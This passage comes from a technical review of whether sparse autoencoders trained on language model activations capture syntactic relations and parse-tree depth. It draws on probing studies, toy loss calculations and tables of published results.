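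Other researchers have found tags that recur across texts. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied how models track entities and their relations in a text. *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* (2026) summarises their finding as a low-dimensional subspace divided into cells, each standing for an entity index and a relation index. Changing activations in this subspace changed the models' predictions about relations. An index such as "second entity" means the same thing in every text, so a dictionary would at least have a recurring pattern to learn.

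The model could combine two word vectors, x and y, with an outer product, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. The resulting matrix, xyᵀ, would have to be compressed to fit into an activation. With m features for each word, there are m² possible products, each with its own direction. A dictionary might therefore learn a latent for "dog as the subject of chase", but only if the combination is common enough in the training data. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a published dictionary that has separate latents for prepositions in scientific texts and in texts about poetry, but no single latent for English prepositions. They consider the evidence mixed on whether real networks use outer products.

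*Order by Scale* found that a small transformer trained on an artificial task stores an ordered pair as a weighted sum of two vectors, with the weights showing which item came first. A dictionary would find both items, but the order would be in the strengths of the latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* confirmed this for a network that copies pairs of items. In one autoencoder, the strength of a single latent had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the network attended to the first item than to the second. Scaling this latent swapped the two items in 77.8% of the outputs where it was active. If a language model marked heads and dependents in this way, an analysis that recorded only which latents were active would miss the direction of every arc.

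### A binding that an autoencoder missed

One small experiment, in *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, tested directly whether an autoencoder recovers a relation that a network is known to use. A two-layer network was trained to read a list of artificial facts, each with an entity, a relation and a value, and answer a question about one of them. It answered perfectly. At the comma after each fact, the first layer wrote the value and, separately, an address for the entity and relation. The second layer found the comma whose address matched the question and returned the value stored there.

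The sum of an entity vector, a relation vector and a constant explained 99.8% of the address's variance. A linear probe read the full address with 100% accuracy. Moving the right address to a different fact, while corrupting the original, made the network return that fact's value.

*Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up by one member of the team, reports results for the autoencoder, which had 1,024 latents and an average of 8 active per token. For each item, the researchers took the latent that identified it best and computed its F1 score, which is 1 if the latent is active on every occurrence of the item and nowhere else.

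| Item | Activation | Mean best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Value | After the first layer | 0.958 |
| Full address | After the first layer | 0.195 |
| Entity | Output of the address head | 0.585 |
| Relation | Output of the address head | 0.778 |

The low score for the full address is partly to be expected. The dictionary was too small to give each of the thousand possible addresses and hundred values its own latent. Separate latents for the addresses were also unnecessary, because each address is the sum of an entity and a relation, so one latent for each entity and one for each relation would be enough. The autoencoder did not cleanly recover the entities and relations either, even at the output of the attention head that wrote only the address, and this result is more informative. It still reconstructed more than 99% of the variance at both places, so its code contained the information, but not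 in separate latents.

### Dictionaries for pairs of words

No one appears to have published the kind of dictionary Wattenberg and Viégas proposed, trained on differences between the words of a sentence. The closest work, *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025), uses differences between whole inputs. It subtracts the embeddings of paired texts that differ in a few unknown concepts, then trains an encoder and decoder to express each difference as a sparse set of changes in those concepts. Applying this method to syntax would mean treating the arcs between two words as the concepts that change.

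Choosing the pairs might not require a parser. Almost half of English arcs join neighbours, so about half the differences between neighbouring words would correspond to a single arc. The resulting dictionary would favour relations that tend to join neighbours, such as determiners.

A bigger problem is that most of the difference between "chased" and "dog" has nothing to do with syntax. A dictionary trained on these differences would use most of its latents for the words' meanings, as an ordinary dictionary does, and would have to describe two words instead of one. Projecting the differences onto the tree subspace first would remove much of this, but finding that subspace requires a probe trained on parsed sentences.

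Crosscoders are another possible starting point. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) describes them as autoencoders that jointly decompose several activations, which may come from different layers, models or positions in the text. It uses one to compare a base model with a reasoning model. A crosscoder over positions would raise the same question of which positions to combine, since a word's head may be one or twenty tokens away.

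Some protein models keep a separate vector for every pair of positions in a protein. *PairSAE* (2026) compresses all the pair vectors involving a given position into a summary that separates the position's two roles, as the first or the second member of a pair. These roles resemble those of head and dependent. The method then trains an autoencoder on this summary together with the position's ordinary vector. A standard language model stores no pair vectors, so a similar method would have to build them from something else.

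The obvious candidate is attention, which already compares tokens in pairs. An attention head scores how strongly word i should attend to word j by multiplying one activation by a query matrix Q and the other by a key matrix K, then taking the dot product of the results. Substituting latents gives, apart from the constants,

(Qh_i) · (Kh_j) ≈ Σ_p Σ_q z_ip z_jq M_pq, where M_pq = (Qd_p) · (Kd_q)

This score has the same form as the dot product in the distance formula, which counts shared arcs. But M_pq need not equal M_qp, so the score from "chased" to "dog" can differ from the score from "dog" to "chased". A pair of latents with a large M_pq, one active on verbs and the other on their subjects, would come closer to representing an arc than any single latent could.

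Researchers have started to study such pairs, though not mainly for grammar. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) computes these scores from the weights alone and uses them to find latents that attend mostly to a few others and latents that attract attention. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) breaks down the attention between two tokens into a few components of the head's weight matrices. This breakdown became sparse during training in a small Pythia model completing sentences with the right person's name.

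Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, isolate one property at a time. They collect query-key pairs that match in that property and pairs that don't, keeping everything else the same. They average the outer product of query and key over each set and subtract one average from the other. The difference shows how many dimensions the attention head uses to compare the property, and which ones. In Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, they found small subspaces for categories of things and for binding. The method finds only properties that the researcher defines in advance, so it could identify a subject subspace, but only if the researcher looks for one.

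A model that can compare two words when needed may not have to store the relation between them. *The Unstoppable Rise of Computational Linguistics in Deep Learning* (2020) makes this argument about transformers in general, which can use attention to extract a relation from two vectors. It adds that accurate parsers have long read dependencies from pairs of token vectors. On this view, the activation at "dog" needs to contain only enough information for a later comparison with "chased" to recover the relation.

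### Words in roles at the end of a sentence

An arc can become a feature of one token if the text contains a token for it. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on mazes written as lists of connections, each consisting of two grid cells followed by a semicolon. Attention heads in the first layer copied information about the two cells to the semicolon, and an autoencoder trained on the activations after that layer found latents for individual connections. One model had a single latent for each connection, while the other used a latent specific to the connection plus a general one for semicolons. Switching these latents on or off changed the path the model produced.

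The mazes used a grid of seven by seven cells, which has only 84 possible connections, and each connection occurs in many mazes. Ordinary sentences have no fixed list of arcs and no dedicated token for each arc, but the activations at the final full stop can summarize the sentence. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, asked whether these activations combine words with their grammatical roles.

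They used the template "the [subject] will [verb] the [object]." with 77 occupations, such as "actor" and "chef", as subjects and objects, and five verbs, which gives 29,645 sentences. They took the last layer's activation at the full stop from three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, and sentence vectors from three embedding models, which represent a text as one vector.

Their hypothesis is a version of the outer product, but it binds each word to a role rather than to another word. "The actor will see the chef" becomes

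actor ⊗ subject + see ⊗ verb + chef ⊗ object

where ⊗ is the outer product. A word has the same vector in every role, and a trained linear map turns the sum into a predicted activation. This explained 90 to 94% of the variance in the embedding models and 64 to 74% in the language models.

The trained map was large enough to give every combination of word and role an unrelated direction, so a good fit alone does not show that "actor" has the same vector as a subject and as an object. In a second experiment, Zhang and McCoy removed seven nouns from the subject position and seven others from the object position in the training sentences, then tested on sentences with the missing combinations. In the embedding models, the average explained variance was 95.1%, compared with 97.3% on new sentences with familiar combinations. They did not report this test for the language models.

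They then trained two kinds of autoencoder on the same vectors, standard top-k and supervised. The supervised kind had one latent for each of the 159 combinations of word and role, and an extra loss that rewarded each latent for matching its combination. They matched each top-k latent to the combination it tracked best on the training sentences. The quality score is the chance that a latent is more active on a random sentence containing its combination than on one without it, so a latent unrelated to its combination would score about 50%.

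| Model | Top-k: variance explained (%) | Top-k: quality (%) | Supervised: variance explained (%) | Supervised: quality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 98.0 | 72.5 | 96.8 | 100.0 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 98.9 | 92.6 | 98.7 | 97.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 97.9 | 80.8 | 96.5 | 99.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 94.1 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 98.4 | 94.0 | 98.9 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0 | 97.9 | 99.1 | 99.5 |

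Zhang and McCoy also calculated an autoencoder's weights directly from their fitted outer-product model instead of training it. This autoencoder explained 96% of the variance on average, and its quality was at least 94.9% in every model.

These results show that one activation can hold latents like "actor as subject", and that standard training can find latents that track such combinations. They are weaker evidence that training finds a clean code. Each sentence contains three combinations, but the selected top-k autoencoders kept 8 to 32 latents active for the embedding models and 64 to 128 for the language models. The quality score is also an average over latents, so it does not show how many of the 159 combinations have a good latent.

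The template also helps because it has only one verb, so each word's role is enough to reconstruct the arcs between subject, verb and object. In "The actor who saw the chef called the judge", the same code would contain two verbs and two objects but would not show who was called.

More specific roles, such as "object of the relative clause on the subject", would settle this but require many latents. If a role is a path of two arcs from the root, 37 relations give up to 1,369 roles, and 77 nouns in each role would need up to about 105,000 latents. A model that builds each combination from a word vector and a role vector doesn't have to store every combination separately, but a standard autoencoder still needs a latent for each. Zhang and McCoy tested only fixed structures, and leave to future work how their account could handle structures that vary from sentence to sentence, such as syntax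 trees.

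## How a sparse dictionary can represent depth in the tree

Depth, unlike an arc, is a number that belongs to a single word, so a latent could represent it. It is less clear how a sparse code would encode the number.

### Four codes for one number

The simplest code is a single latent whose activation grows with depth. The dictionary could also have a separate latent for each level. A third option is a latent for each relation on the path from the root, so that a word's depth is the number of relation latents active on it. The table shows these codes for "The dog chased a cat", with depth counted in arcs from the root.

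| Word | Depth | Strength of one graded latent | Latent for the level | Latents for relations on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chased | 0 | 0 | "depth 0" | none |
| dog | 1 | 1 | "depth 1" | subject |
| The | 2 | 2 | "depth 2" | subject, determiner |
| cat | 1 | 1 | "depth 1" | object |
| a | 2 | 2 | "depth 2" | object, determiner |

The graded latent needs only one dictionary entry, but it encodes depth entirely in its activation strength, so whether it is active only separates the root from the other words. Level latents, one for each depth, would be easier to recognise, and a dozen would cover almost every sentence. Either code uses about one of the 20 latents that a typical autoencoder allows per token.

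Deeper words use more relation latents. In a top-k autoencoder with k = 20, a word 12 arcs deep could have as few as eight latents left for its meaning, the topic and everything else. L0 is also 20 for every word, whatever its depth, so a researcher has to identify the relation latents before counting them. BatchTopK relaxes the limit by allowing deep words to use more than 20 latents.

Counting active latents also fails when a relation repeats. In "a friend of a colleague of Anna", "Anna" is two arcs below "friend", but both arcs have the same relation, so one relation latent is active at strength 2. Depth is therefore the sum of the strengths. This code also requires a word's activation to hold the whole path from the root. If the activation holds only the label of the word's own incoming arc, which is what DepProbe reads, every word except the root has one active relation latent, whatever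 its depth.

Lastly, several overlapping latents could represent depth together. One might activate most strongly at depth 1 and half as strongly at depths 0 and 2, and another might peak at depth 3. The depth would then be determined by their relative strengths rather than by any single latent.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found an arrangement like this for a different whole number. Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku can break lines correctly in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters are already on the line. These counts lie along a curve in activation space, and families of sparse features divide the curve among them, each responding to one range of counts. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a replication on open models, reports autoencoder latents whose strength peaks at one position and falls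 off on either side. Automatically generated labels often didn't reflect these latents' role in counting. Like depth, a character count is a whole number that applies to every token, but it takes many more values.

### Depth as a direction

The exact embedding of Coenen and colleagues makes the squared length of a word's vector equal to its depth, and Hewitt and Manning's depth probe reads this squared length. In the same embedding, depth is also a linear function of the vector. Let s be the sum of all the arc vectors in the sentence:

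s = e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄

A word's position p is the sum of the perpendicular unit vectors for the arcs on its path from the root. Each of these arcs adds 1 to the dot product p · s, so the dot product equals the word's depth. For example, "The" is at (1, 1, 0, 0) and s is (1, 1, 1, 1), so the dot product is 2. "Chased" is the root, so it is at zero and its dot product is 0.

This still works when all arcs of one type share a relation direction, as long as s is the sum of the relation directions, with each counted once. It also works in cases where the squared length fails, such as "Anna" in the last row of the table, where "friend" is the root.

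| Word | Position | Depth | Dot product with s | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | subject | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The | subject + determiner | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Anna | 2 × noun modifier | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Shared directions also make s the same vector in every sentence. If each sentence had its own arc vectors, s would vary between sentences, and projecting onto a fixed direction could give depth only if all arc vectors had a common component along it. Limisiewicz and Mareček's single depth direction works across sentences in BERT-large, so arcs in different sentences must share something in that model, whether relation directions or a component common to all arcs.

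A sparse dictionary may have no depth latent even if the activations have a depth direction. Suppose there are 37 perpendicular relation directions, each of length 1. Their sum points along the depth direction and has length √37, or about 6.1. Going one arc deeper therefore adds a vector of length 1 but moves the word only 1/6.1, or 0.16, along the depth direction. An autoencoder that describes "dog" with a depth latent alone leaves 97% of the word's squared length in the tree subspace unexplained. A subject latent alone explains all of that squared length, and it also counts as one active latent.

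On a word d arcs deep, with no relation repeated, the depth latent reduces the squared error by d²/37, compared with 1 for any single relation latent, so it is the better choice from depth 7. If the relation latents are already active, however, there is no error left for it to remove. Depth would then have no latent of its own, but it could still be read linearly from the sparse code as the sum of the relation latents' strengths.

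A depth latent becomes more useful if all arc vectors share a component. Suppose a quarter of each vector's squared length lies along one shared direction and the remaining parts are perpendicular to one another. At depth 3, a latent for the shared direction removes as much error as a relation latent, and at greater depths it removes more. Whether training produces a depth latent may therefore depend on how large the shared component is in real models, which a probe's accuracy does not measure.

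### Probes for depth

Evidence that models represent depth along a direction comes from several kinds of tree, most recently from trees that models reason over. Dawes and colleagues gave language models a drawing of a small binary tree with randomly numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path between two or three of them. They collected the activations at the node numbers in each answer and reduced them to their 10 main directions of variation. They used ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights, to predict depth from these.

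The table gives the correlation between predicted and true depth on held-out answers, at each model's best layer. The reasoning models are versions of Qwen trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and the chat models are from the Qwen 1.5 family.

| Model | Paths fully correct (%) | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, 1.5 billion parameters | 22.7 | 0.39 |
| Reasoning, 7 billion | 70.5 | 0.42 |
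| Reasoning, 14 billion | 88.5 | 0.37 |
| Chat, 1.8 billion | 2.5 | 0.21 |
| Chat, 7 billion | 7.1 | 0.30 |
| Chat, 14 billion | 17.9 | 0.34 |

These correlations are modest for trees that are at most two levels deep. They may also be slightly too high, because Dawes and colleagues did not use separate data to choose the best layer. Part of the signal could come from position in the answer, since a shortest path often climbs towards the root and then descends, which makes its middle nodes shallower than its ends. But the probes improved when the researchers kept up to 50 directions of variation instead of 10, so the smaller subspace may miss some of the information in the activations.

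When Dawes and colleagues tested the probes on trees three or four levels deep, distance transferred strongly but depth did not, with a correlation of only about 0.2 to 0.3 even on correct answers. They suggest that depth needs a stable reference point at the root, while distance needs only the relative positions of two nodes. A graded latent would have the same weakness if the root's position changed between contexts.

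Their other tests gave higher correlations. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, they asked another language model which steps of a solution depended on which earlier steps, and used its answers to define each step's depth. Among the models with 14 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.49 for the reasoning model and 0.52 for the chat model. On questions about tree structure from the benchmark HiBench, the correlation for the reasoning model was 0.91. But the model answered only 2 of the 83 held-out questions about leaf nodes correctly, so depth can be easy to read from a model's activations even when its answers are wrong.

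In the tree task, Dawes and colleagues also deleted the five distance dimensions and the depth direction together, which lowered accuracy about as much as deleting the six main directions of variation across the whole response. They deleted the depth direction by itself only on the maths problems. The reasoning model then lost 3.0% of its correct answers, compared with 2.7% when they deleted a random subspace, a difference of one problem in about 364. The chat model lost 18.4%, compared with 6.2%. The evidence that models use a depth direction therefore comes mainly from one chat model, and it concerns the steps of an argument.

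For parse trees, the most direct evidence comes from older studies of LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. *How LSTM Encodes Syntax* (Shibata, Uchiumi and Mochihashi, 2020) trained LSTMs on Penn Treebank sentences with the phrase brackets written into the text, so that depth is the number of open brackets. When the brackets had no labels, a single entry of the network's memory vector rose or fell by about 1 at each bracket and had a correlation of 0.998 with depth, which makes it a nearly pure example of the graded code.

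With labelled brackets, no single entry followed the nesting of verb phrases or noun phrases so closely. A weighted sum of entries still reached 0.995 for verb phrases when the text also contained the words. The network's memory also tracked the nesting in ordinary text without brackets, but less accurately. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) also tested an LSTM. A regression on all of its hidden units explained 85% of the variance in syntactic tree depth, and a small group of units had unusually large weights.

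In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on Python code, which also has visible brackets. They fixed most of its weights at zero, which forces each concept into few units. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the context and writes the result to a single entry of the activation. The size of that entry represents how deeply lists are nested, and a later head uses it to choose between closing one list and closing two. Because the entry is an average, it shrinks as a list gets longer, and the network fails on long lists. The entry therefore depends on both depth and length, and the same could be true of a depth latent in a language model.

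*Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* comes closest to ordinary parse depth in transformers, although its probe predicts changes in depth. For each pair of neighbouring words, a linear classifier predicts how much deeper or shallower their smallest shared phrase is than that of the previous pair. In ((The dog) (chased (a cat))), the smallest shared phrases are the first noun phrase, the sentence, the verb phrase and the second noun phrase, with depths 2, 1, 2 and 3 if the sentence is level 1. The changes are therefore −1, +1 and +1. Two more classifiers predict phrase labels, and the outputs of all three determine the whole tree.

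The trees rebuilt from RoBERTa's activations had a labelled F1 score (which combines the precision and recall of the recovered phrases) of 82.6%, compared with 51.4% for BERT with random weights. This score depends on all three classifiers, so it does not measure how well the change in depth alone was predicted. The classifiers also use the activations of two words at several layers, whereas a standard latent uses one word at one layer.

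The phrase labels do not seem to come mainly from word meaning. In a related test, a probe predicted the label of the smallest phrase containing any two words with 84.4% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 73.7% when the researchers replaced two thirds of the words with others from similar grammatical contexts, which made the sentences nonsensical. None of these results shows a single depth direction for parse trees in a current language model.

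### Capture and tiling

The probes don't show how a sparse autoencoder would divide a quantity like depth among its features. Bhalla and colleagues studied this for quantities such as temperature and years. They extended the linear representation hypothesis so that each term in the sum can be either a multiple of one direction or a point on a manifold, a curved shape with few dimensions. A circle, for example, has one degree of freedom but lies in a plane, so it takes two directions to describe.

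In their terms, an autoencoder captures a manifold if a small fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it. Their theorem assumes that the manifold lies in a flat space with m dimensions, and that m of the decoder directions span exactly that space. It also assumes that every two directions in the dictionary have a cosine below 1/(2m − 1), and that the autoencoder reconstructs the manifold with a small error. Under these conditions, the same m latents are enough for every point, with an error proportional to the original one. For a circle, m is 2, so the cosines must be below 1/3. For a quantity on a straight line, m is 1 and the limit is 1, so the dictionary needs only the right direction and no duplicate of it.

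The theorem's guarantee is weaker for depth than this suggests, because it assumes an ideal procedure that chooses latents and can give them negative strengths. A real encoder is a single linear step whose outputs cannot be negative. The theorem also treats the manifold by itself, while a word's depth is mixed with everything else in the activation. Applied to all 20 latents on a token, the same condition would require cosines between latent directions below 1/39, which is impossible for 16,384 directions in BERT-base's 768 dimensions. Because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, capture could still occur, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it.

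When an autoencoder has more latents for a manifold than it needs, it can instead tile the manifold, with each latent active on only one patch. Bhalla and colleagues call this shattering when the patches barely overlap and usually one latent is active at a time. They call it dilution when several latents are active at each point, neighbouring points share some of them, and no small group covers the whole manifold. The latents for levels of depth in the first table are an example of shattering, and the overlapping ones are an example of dilution.

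One test of this used artificial data made from 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments, placed in 128 dimensions. Each data point was the sum of points from four of the shapes. The top-k autoencoders trained on this data had 512 latents, with k from 3 to 25. When k was low, the latents split the shapes into unrelated pieces. At intermediate values, small groups of latents captured whole shapes, and at high values the code became diluted. Capture was best near k = 4, but the groups of latents stood out most clearly when k was between about 8 and 16. Four of these shapes together occupy about 10 dimensions on average, so capturing them takes a k in roughly that range.

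Bhalla and colleagues next trained autoencoders of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, most of them with 64, 128 or 256 active latents per token. They used prompts in which one quantity varied, such as "They are 40 years old", and measured how many latents it took to reconstruct the resulting shape. The variance explained kept rising until the number of latents was well above the shape's dimension. They conclude that these autoencoders dilute manifolds.

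Among the latents for calendar years, some followed the last digit and were active every ten years, and others followed the decade. For temperature, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post from the company where many of the researchers work, describes one latent for cold weather and another for extreme heat. Latents for sentence length, which is closer to syntax, were also active over overlapping ranges. Autoencoders of different designs generally learned latents that matched poorly, but the geometry they captured for a given manifold was much more similar.

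The result is relevant to depth because several of the quantities, including temperature, age and sentence length, lie roughly along a line, as one would expect depth to. But the number of latents needed per shape is an average over all the shapes, so it does not show how strongly the dilution affects the simplest ones.

### Recovering the group

If a manifold is spread over many latents, a researcher has to find which ones belong together. Bhalla and colleagues do this by recording only whether each latent is active, with s = 1 for active and s = −1 for inactive, and fitting an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

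p(s) ∝ exp( Σ over pairs of J_ij s_i s_j + Σ over latents of h_i s_i )

h_i accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling J_ij measures how strongly latents i and j depend on each other after accounting for all other latents. Latents that jointly capture a manifold are active together, so their couplings are mostly positive. In shattering, latents exclude one another, so their couplings are negative. In dilution, some couplings are positive and others negative. Clustering the latents by the size of their couplings gives candidate groups.

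On three manifolds with known groups, these couplings separated the groups clearly, as did a simpler measure of how often one latent is active when another is. Similarity between decoder directions did not separate them, because latents that cover different patches of the same manifold can point in very different directions. Applied to an autoencoder with 32,768 latents, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for imprecision in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still call the approach a workaround, because many latents respond to a mixture of things, which blurs the groups.

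### Why tiling can lower the loss

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) show in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* why training might tile a shape with many latents when a few could capture it. They trained autoencoders to reconstruct points on a circle of radius 1, with a penalty on the sum of the latents' strengths. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, are enough to reach every point, but the total loss kept falling slightly as they added more. It could take dozens of latents before the loss stopped improving.

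The reason is the penalty on total strength. A point halfway between "up" and "right" requires a strength of 0.71 on each of those latents, for a total of 1.41, whereas a latent pointing straight at it needs a strength of only 1. Averaged over the circle, and assuming exact reconstruction with the lowest possible total strength, the total is 1.27 with four evenly spaced latents, 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with 24, so each further latent reduces it by less than the one before.

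The gain largely disappears when the points also vary in distance from the centre. When Michaud and colleagues repeated the experiment with distances between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each sign. They consider this case more realistic because features in real networks vary in intensity.

They also modelled how an autoencoder should divide its latents among features. If feature i is present on a share p_i of the data and n_i latents leave a loss of L_i(n_i) on it, the best division minimises

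Σ p_i L_i(n_i)

for a fixed total number of latents. A very common manifold can therefore take many latents away from rarer features if tiling it more finely keeps lowering the loss. In one simulation with a single such manifold, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real autoencoders behave this way. In Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, they looked for decoder directions packed tightly together, as fine tiling would produce, and found few. In the autoencoder they inspected, each such direction's nearest neighbour belonged to a latent that was never active.

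### What this implies for parse depth

None of these autoencoder experiments tested parse depth. Unlike the quantities they did test, parse depth takes only a few values and is present on every word.

Depth takes only a few values, which limits tiling. If the levels lie on a straight line, separate latents would all have the same decoder direction and could not reduce the error. The result for varying distances then suggests two latents, one for words deeper than some middle value and one for shallower words. The constant c can set that middle value, because every word has a depth. In the running example, the graded latent has a total strength of 6 over the five words when depth is measured from the root, while the two latents have a total of 3 when it is measured from depth 1. A penalty on total strength would therefore favour the pair.

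Tiling could help if the levels lie on a curve, but only until each level has its own latent. A curve is plausible because the mix of relations changes with depth. In many sentences, the subject and object of the main verb are at depth 1, while determiners are mostly deeper. The average position of words at each level would then change direction with depth as well as move further out. The results on Llama suggest that the latents would overlap rather than divide the levels neatly.

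Every word has a depth, so depth has the largest possible weight in the allocation model of Michaud and colleagues. Training should therefore assign latents to depth before rarer features that reduce the loss as much per occurrence. Depth has only about a dozen levels, so it is unlikely to take many latents from those features. But its latents would be active on a large share of words, and sparse training gives less reason to single out a feature that is always present. The artificial data of Bhalla and colleagues did not include such a feature, since each shape was absent from 44 of every 48 data points on average.

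A latent whose strength encodes depth from the root would be active on almost every word, so the Ising model would give it a large h and weak couplings. The search for groups would also miss the depth, because the model only uses whether a latent is active, not how strongly. Separate latents for each level would be easier to find, because only one would be active on each word.

Another way to search is to plot each latent's average strength against depth, but word class can be confounded with depth. In "The dog chased a cat", both nouns are at depth 1 and both articles are at depth 2, so a latent for articles would look the same as a latent for depth 2. Telling them apart requires comparing words of the same class at different depths, such as the article of the main subject and the article of a noun inside a relative clause.

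## What the sparsity objective keeps and what it drops

Latents for depth or relations would be active on almost every word, but a sparse autoencoder has only a few active latents per word. Whether it learns to use any of them for the tree depends largely on how much of the activations' variance the tree accounts for.

### Lost information and scattered information

An autoencoder can drop the information about the syntactic tree from its reconstruction x̂, so that no probe can read distances or depth from x̂. It can also keep that information in x̂ but spread it over many latents, none of which represents an arc, a relation or depth.

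These failures need different tests. To check for loss, a researcher can apply a structural probe to x̂ instead of x, and train a new probe on x̂ in case the relevant directions have shifted. Checking for scattering requires comparing individual latents with parse trees. The autoencoder for the small network that looked up artificial facts is an example of scattering, because it reconstructed the activations well but had no clean latents for entities and relations.

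In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat recovering a structure and reconstructing activations as separate goals. They say a search for a grammatical feature might fail because of the choice of activations, the constraints on the dictionary, the training data or the encoder. They warn that an inactive latent does not mean the information is absent.

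Good reconstruction limits how much of the tree the autoencoder can lose, but it does not limit scattering. Suppose the tree subspace holds a share t of the variance and the autoencoder leaves a share U of the total unexplained. Even if all of the error fell in the tree subspace, the autoencoder would lose at most U/t of the variance there. With t = 0.02, it would lose at most a quarter if U = 0.005, but could lose all of it if U = 0.12.

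### The cost of a signal on every word

The calculation below is a toy model, not a published result. It sets the average variance of a word's activation to 1. It assumes that the tree subspace holds 2% of that variance, spread equally across words, and is perpendicular to everything else.

If the autoencoder ignores the subspace, the constant c still supplies its average value, so the unexplained share rises by at most 0.02, for example from 0.12 to 0.14. A researcher comparing two dictionaries could overlook so small an increase. But a probe that reads only the subspace would predict a distance of zero between every pair of words in the reconstruction.

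Keeping the subspace takes at least one active latent on every word. With a penalty on total strength, a latent whose true strength is a, and whose assigned strength is z, contributes

(a − z)² + λz

to the loss. The minimum is at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is smaller than λ/2. A latent is therefore worth using if the variance it explains, a², is greater than λ²/4. The more latents share the 2%, the smaller a becomes.

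| Active tree latents per word | Variance each explains | Kept if λ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.09 |

The penalty also shrinks the latents that survive. At λ = 0.1, a single tree latent loses 0.05 of its strength of 0.14, which leaves 12.5% of the subspace's variance unexplained. Four latents lose 0.05 each, which leaves half of that variance unexplained. Because the penalty subtracts the same amount from every latent, weak ones lose a larger share of their strength. If every strength instead shrank by the same factor, the distances would keep their order and the spanning tree would not change.

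A top-k autoencoder has no such penalty. It keeps a tree latent if that latent removes more error than the weakest one it would displace. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained top-k autoencoders with k = 64 on the middle layers of ten language models. These left 12 to 33% of the variance outside one dominant direction unexplained, so the average active latent explained roughly 1.0 to 1.4%. A single tree latent that explains 2% is above that average and would be kept. Four latents that explain 0.5% each are below it, but they could still explain more than the weakest of the 64. At k = 20 they would be less likely to be kept, because only the strongest latents remain.

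For a given share of the variance, a signal equally present on every word incurs the largest sparsity penalty. For example, a topic could hold 2% of the variance, like the tree, but occur on only one word in 20. On those words it explains 0.4 of the average variance per word, so a penalty on total strength keeps it up to λ = 1.26. The topic adds 0.05 to the average L0, while a single tree latent adds 1. Both reduce the error by the same amount, so an autoencoder that limits average L0, such as BatchTopK, would represent the topic first.

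### How much variance the tree subspace holds

The 2% is an assumption, and probing studies do not appear to report the true figure. A researcher could easily measure it by projecting the activations onto the directions that the probe reads and dividing the variance of the result by the total variance. This would be an upper limit for the tree itself, because the same directions also carry other information, such as word class.

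The number of dimensions in a subspace is a poor guide to how much variance it explains, because variance is not spread evenly over dimensions. A rank-64 probe reads about 8% of the 768 dimensions of BERT-base, but its share of the variance may be different. Chi and colleagues similarly describe the tree subspace of multilingual BERT as a small part of the representation because it has few dimensions. The usefulness of a direction for syntax may also be a poor guide to its variance. *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space* (2019) found no relation between the variance that a principal component explains and the syntactic information it carries. That study used word vectors that do not depend on context, so the result may not hold for language model activations.

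In many current models, one direction accounts for most of the variance. Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component accounted for 70 to 99.9% of it in the middle layers. They trace this to massive activations, extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. If the tree subspace lies outside that component, the subspace can account for at most 3% of the total variance in GPT-2 and 0.1% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

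The usual score can then hide a large loss. If the first component holds a share w of the variance, and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of the total ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share of the rest

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the rest unexplained. Any tree information in that model would be in the rest, so explaining 99.96% of the total variance does not guarantee that the autoencoders preserved it.

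The problem is smaller in some models and dictionaries. Massive activations in Llama-3.1-8B occur mainly at the first token, and leaving out that token lowers the first component's share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen, the share stays at 99.7% even without it. In Gemma Scope 2, a public set of autoencoders, the share left unexplained outside the first component is about 2.1 times the overall unexplained share. Delisle and Tan also trained autoencoders on activations with the first component removed, then added it back, which reduced the remaining error by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8 to 4.9% in the other models they tested.

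### Latents that are active on most tokens

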